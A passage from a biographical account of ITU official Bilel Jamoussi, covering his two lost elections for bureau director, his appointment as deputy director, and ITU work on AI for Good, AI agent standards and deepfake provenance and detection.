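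He also says he led a smart-cities initiative "for more than 200 cities worldwide". This appears to be United for Smart Sustainable Cities, which the ITU runs with other UN bodies. Participating cities measure themselves against a common list of indicators, such as internet access, air quality and electricity supply, and can compare their results. His figure of 200 would measure the programme's reach, but not whether conditions in those cities improved.

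His remaining claims are harder to test. He mentions "politically sensitive allocations" of phone numbers, but names none. One such allocation in these years was Kosovo's country code, +383, which the ITU assigned in 2016 after Serbia and Kosovo reached a deal brokered by the European Union. He also chaired the disciplinary boards and the committee that manages the ITU's staff health insurance.

### Critics of the ITU

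The quarrel over G.8113.1 was a small part of a larger argument about the ITU and the internet. In December 2012, a few days after the WTSA ended, governments met again in Dubai to revise the ITU's treaty on international telecommunications. According to the 2014 CV that Touré circulated, Jamoussi advised the conference's chairman and was the adviser in charge of accessibility and electronic waste. The treaty has a short article on each. Other parts were far more contentious. Eighty-nine states signed the treaty, but the United States, Britain and more than 50 others did not, many of them fearing that the new wording on security and spam would give governments an excuse to control the internet.

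A similar argument broke out in 2019, when Huawei and other Chinese members proposed that the ITU study "New IP", a redesign of the protocol that carries all internet traffic. Huawei argued that future uses such as remote surgery would need guaranteed delivery times, which ordinary internet routing doesn't provide. The IETF replied in 2020 that it saw no evidence that the existing protocols couldn't evolve to meet those needs, and that replacing them wholesale would be harmful. Other critics thought the design would make it easier for governments to monitor users or cut them off.

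Jamoussi's department had to process these proposals like any others, because any member may submit proposals and the staff cannot reject one on political grounds. New IP needed broad support among the members to advance, and it never became a Recommendation.

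## Two lost elections, the deputy directorship and work on AI standards

Jamoussi first ran for director of the bureau at the 2014 Plenipotentiary Conference in Busan, South Korea, while he was still leading the Study Groups Department. Malcolm Johnson was leaving the post after two terms, and Jamoussi lost the election to Chaesub Lee. He ran again in Bucharest in 2022, when Lee was also leaving after two terms, and lost to Seizo Onoe.

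### The two ballots

A candidate needs more than half of the member states' votes to win. If nobody gets a majority, the states vote again, and candidates with little support tend to withdraw between rounds. Only the top two candidates from the third round go on to a fourth. Johnson was elected deputy secretary-general in Busan in the fourth round. According to ITU (2014), he received 42 of 156 votes in the first round, against four rivals, and 104 of 168 in the last.

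Both of Jamoussi's elections ended after one round.

| | Busan, 24 October 2014 | Bucharest, 30 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | Chaesub Lee (South Korea), 87 | Seizo Onoe (Japan), 93 |
| Second | Bilel Jamoussi (Tunisia), 50 | Bilel Jamoussi (Tunisia), 65 |
| Third | Ahmet Erdinç Çavuşoğlu (Turkey), 32 | Thomas Zielke (Germany), 21 |
| Votes needed | 85 | 90 |

ITU (2022) counted 181 states as present and voting in Bucharest, but the three candidates' votes add up to 179. The ITU announced a required majority of 90, which matches a total of 179, so two states probably cast blank or invalid ballots.

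Jamoussi came close to forcing a second round in both elections, but he was a long way from winning one. Lee had two votes more than he needed, and Onoe had three. If three of Lee's supporters had voted for Jamoussi instead, there would have been a second round, but Jamoussi would have needed all 32 of Çavuşoğlu's votes as well to reach exactly the 85 needed to win. In 2022, four of Onoe's votes and all 21 of Zielke's would have given him exactly the 90 he needed.

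### The 2022 campaign

In an interview with the ITU's magazine before the Bucharest vote, Jamoussi set out three priorities. First, he wanted to help members restructure the study groups, which the WTSA had left unchanged that March. Restructuring is the members' decision, so he promised them "data, expertise, and guidance". Second, he wanted to get new standards into use faster in developing countries by working with the ITU's development bureau and regional offices. Third, he wanted the bureau itself to work differently, with more online and hybrid meetings and AI tools for collaboration.

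He said he already knew the job and would not need "a newcomer's learning curve". He also argued that his election would ensure "rotation among regions in TSB". The three previous directors came from China, Britain and South Korea, and no African had ever held the post. The ITU puts China, South Korea and Japan in the same one of its five electoral regions, so Onoe's election kept the post in Lee's region. Rashid Ismailov, the Russian candidate for secretary-general, made a broader complaint in ITU News Magazine's *Plenipotentiary Conference 2022* (2022) that only 24 countries, by his count, had ever supplied an elected official.

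Under the ITU's constitution, states should consider geographical balance when they fill the five top posts, but none of the posts is reserved for a particular region. States that wanted an African among the five could also vote for one as director of the development bureau, since four of the six candidates for that post that year were African. One of them, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, won.

Onoe, a former chief technology officer of the Japanese mobile operator NTT DOCOMO, made the opposite case to Jamoussi's. In *Acceptance speech*, he said that being "an outsider of the ITU" would bring a new diversity to its leadership. He also recalled that Houlin Zhao, then secretary-general, had called him "the father of 5G" at a Japanese reception three months earlier, which may have helped his campaign. Jamoussi also had 15 years in industry, but by 2022 he had spent almost as long at the ITU.

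In the same speech, Onoe thanked Jamoussi and Zielke as friends and said he would be happy to work with them. Jamoussi became his deputy within a year.

### Deputy director by appointment

The ITU advertised the deputy's post on 1 March 2023, two months after Onoe took office, and accepted applications until 1 May. In a letter accompanying the ITU's *Vacancy Notice No. 1047D-2023/TSB-TSP/EXTERNAL/D2* (2023), Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin asked governments to invite qualified people to apply, especially women. Candidates from outside the ITU could also apply, but they needed an advanced degree, at least twenty years' experience, a reputation in the field and "substantial experience with the work of the ITU-T", conditions that suited Jamoussi well.

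The post is at grade D2, the higher of the UN's two director grades. The advertised salary started at $117,280 a year, plus a cost-of-living allowance of $108,015. The contract was for two years, renewable for two more. Jamoussi left the Study Groups Department on 31 August 2023. If he started the new job straight away on these terms, the ITU has already renewed his contract once, and it will run out around September 2027.

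The deputy represents the director in the ITU's management committees and prepares the sector's part in Council meetings and Plenipotentiary Conferences. He heads the secretariats of the WTSA and of the advisory group that meets between assemblies, and makes sure the staff carry out the decisions of both. He also manages relations with other standards bodies, mainly the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which cover most industries outside telecommunications.

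The job originally included heading the bureau's Policy Department, which handles communications, finance, staffing, membership and a research journal. The ITU appears to have since combined that department with Jamoussi's old one. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, which covers the ITU's 2025 sessions on AI standards, already lists him as chief of the Study Groups and Policy Department. He therefore oversees the staff who support the technical committees and those who prepare the sector's policy meetings.

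### The New Delhi assembly

The first WTSA after his appointment took place in New Delhi from 15 to 24 October 2024. Jamoussi did much the same work there as in Geneva two years earlier, but it was now part of his regular job. Before the assembly, he told Telecom Review Asia about plans to involve more women and young people in standards work and to introduce new study groups.

The members merged the cable television and multimedia study groups into a new Study Group 21, reducing the total from eleven to ten. The change was modest compared with the thorough restructuring that Jamoussi and others had hoped for, but it went further than the Geneva assembly had. The members also adopted Resolution 101, the assembly's first on AI, which gave the sector's work on AI standards its own mandate, although study groups had been writing such standards for years.

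### AI for Good

Much of Jamoussi's public work since 2023 has been on AI, which the ITU did not mention in its list of the deputy's duties that year. Most of this work is connected with AI for Good, which began in June 2017 as a three-day conference in Geneva. The ITU organised the conference with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American charity that runs technology competitions, to discuss how AI could help with problems such as disease and hunger.

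The conference is now an annual summit with a year-round programme. In ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), Bogdan-Martin lists over 50 UN partners, almost daily webinars, contests for start-ups, a robotics competition for young people and training courses. According to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), more than 12,000 people from 177 countries came to the July 2026 summit and a UN forum on digital development held the same week.

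Attendance figures don't show whether any of this AI has done much good. Some of the ITU's individual projects are easier to judge. One AI-based map, for example, compares where people live with where mobile networks reach to find places where nobody would receive an emergency alert on their phone. The ITU has results for 33 countries and is training regulators in Somalia and Madagascar to use the map. If those countries extend their networks or install sirens in the gaps, the benefit should be fairly easy to see.

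The ITU has given two accounts of who started AI for Good. It writes in Jamoussi's current staff biography that he "co-founded and manages" the summit. In a 2022 interview in ITU News Magazine, Lee, who was director in 2017 and was then running for deputy secretary-general, said "I launched AI for Good". Both could be true, since a director can approve a project that his staff designed.

Jamoussi's interview in the same issue makes his claim look weaker. Asked about his achievements, he listed eight, including the smart-cities programme and chairing internal staff committees. He left out AI for Good, although the summit was already five years old and well known, and he was asking governments to put him in charge of the bureau that ran it. He may have played a part in 2017, but he evidently didn't consider it one of his main achievements when he gave the interview.

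The ITU's AI for Good website lists Jamoussi in 21 sessions from 7 to 10 July 2026. Three of them overlapped for more than two hours on the morning of 8 July, so he presumably only opened some of them or attended briefly.

### Standards for AI

The ITU counts over 470 "AI standards and related publications", including drafts. Many deal with AI in telecommunications, such as software that predicts call quality or balances network load. Beyond telecommunications, Study Group 5 has a standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems, and Study Group 17 is working on security threats and identity management for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

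Agents are also the subject of a focus group that ITU (2026) announced at the summit on 9 July. If an agent asks a bank to make a payment, the bank needs to know whose agent it is and whether that person has authorised the payment. CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that the group will also consider how agents can remain controllable and "subject to meaningful human oversight". Like other focus groups, it will do only preparatory work.

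#### Deepfakes and the origin of a video

The work on deepfakes, realistic but fake images, video or sound, is further along. The ITU, ISO and IEC lead it together, according to eTrade for all, and their AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration has produced a technical paper and a policy paper on detection. Jamoussi's duties include managing relations with ISO and IEC, and the ITU lists him at a workshop on multimedia authenticity in May 2024.

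One approach is to record where a genuine video came from. Suppose a news agency films a minister's speech. The camera calculates a "hash", a short code that depends on every bit of the file, and signs it with a secret key. The signed record stays with the video and can include the time and the agency's name. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. If somebody has altered the minister's words, the hashes differ and the check fails. An editor who only crops the picture can add a second signed record that describes the change.

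The record is easily lost, because many platforms delete attached data when they compress a video, and a screen recording doesn't copy it. A watermark is harder to remove. It hides information in the picture itself, for example as slight changes in brightness that software can detect but people don't notice. The ITU was developing standards for video watermarks that include the creator's identity and the time, according to the Reuters story *UN report urges stronger measures to detect AI-driven deepfakes* (Le Poidevin, 2025).

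Cameras, editing software and social media platforms need to handle these records the same way, just as the phones in Tunis and Lyon both needed G.711. Farzaneh Badiei, founder of the research firm Digital Medusa, told Le Poidevin that "patchworks of standards and solutions" could make a harmful deepfake more effective. Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe wanted more platforms to show users where an image came from. A standard can specify how to do this, but ITU Recommendations are not binding.

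Even a perfect record can't show that the events in a video really happened. The signature shows who signed the video and that nobody has changed it since, but someone could have pointed a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake. A fraudster can also leave out the record, and viewers can't treat its absence as proof of a fake because most genuine videos don't have one either. Including the creator's identity could endanger people who film a protest or police violence, unless they can choose to stay anonymous.

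The other approach is software that looks for traces of manipulation in the video itself. This needs no cooperation from the person who made the video, but it can raise many false alarms. Suppose a platform checks a million videos, of which 1,000 are fake, with software that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine videos. It would catch 950 fakes but also flag 9,990 genuine videos, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. A common test would at least let platforms compare the error rates of different products before buying one.

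### His statements on AI

Jamoussi spoke to Reuters at the AI for Good summit in Geneva on 11 July 2025, the day the ITU released a report on deepfakes. He said trust in social media had fallen because "people don't know what's true and what's fake", and called deepfakes a top challenge because generative AI can make them so realistic. Reuters gave his title as chief of the Study Groups Department, which was nearly two years out of date.

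He spoke at more length about developing countries in a 2025 interview with the Rwandan newspaper The New Times. Bizimungu's *Is there risk AI policies might become symbolic in Africa* introduced the interview with ITU findings that 118 countries had taken no part in global discussions on AI governance and over 80% had no national AI policy. Jamoussi said that Africa had only 1% of the world's computing and data storage capacity, and that too little funding and data held back AI tools for local languages. He suggested that a continental body for AI governance, research and innovation could help governments coordinate their policies.

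Bizimungu also asked whether African AI policies might remain symbolic. Jamoussi recommended clear objectives, deadlines, performance indicators and regular checks on progress. This is sensible advice, but he didn't name a country whose policy had failed or say who should do the checking. His answers are mostly about existing ITU and African Union programmes, as one might expect from an official who works for all the member states.

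When Bizimungu asked whether the world should treat internet access and smartphones as public goods or human rights, Jamoussi avoided the question almost entirely and cited a UN affordability target. The target is for basic broadband in poorer countries to cost less than 2% of average monthly income per person, and 114 of 188 economies met it in 2023, up from 103 a year earlier. He also mentioned lower taxes on phones and network equipment, and said operators could cut costs by sharing infrastructure.

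Jamoussi presented the coming AI for Good Summit in Montreal on 29 June 2026, at an event on optical networks for AI, a subject close to his old field at Nortel (Jamoussi, 2026, *ITU & the AI for Good Summit journey*).

Jamoussi did not discuss losing control of AI systems or catastrophic risks from AI in the Reuters report or the New Times interview. Neither piece includes a question about these subjects, so his views on them remain unknown.

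### After the Doha conference

Jamoussi did not run for director a third time. ITU's *Elections*, its list of candidates for the 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, names only Onoe for the post. Jamoussi would have had to challenge Onoe, the director he works for, and ITU directors seeking a second term are hard to beat. In 2014, the heads of the radio and development bureaus ran unopposed and each received all 166 votes.

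The conference ended on 27 November, two weeks after Onoe's re-election. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) summarises the priorities the conference set for the ITU for the next four years. On AI, the states agreed to promote "secure and interoperable use", support the development of international standards, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from the technology. These goals largely continue the bureau's existing work. In March, Bogdan-Martin had reported that the ITU needed more money for this work.

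Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the conference's Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Governments had arrived with competing proposals on the ITU's role in running the internet, including on whether to reopen the treaty that had divided them in Dubai in 2012. The ITU did not say in its closing announcement how the conference settled these disputes, and only authorised users can read the provisional Final Acts. Until the ITU publishes them, it will be hard to tell how much new work on AI the states gave Onoe and Jamoussi.
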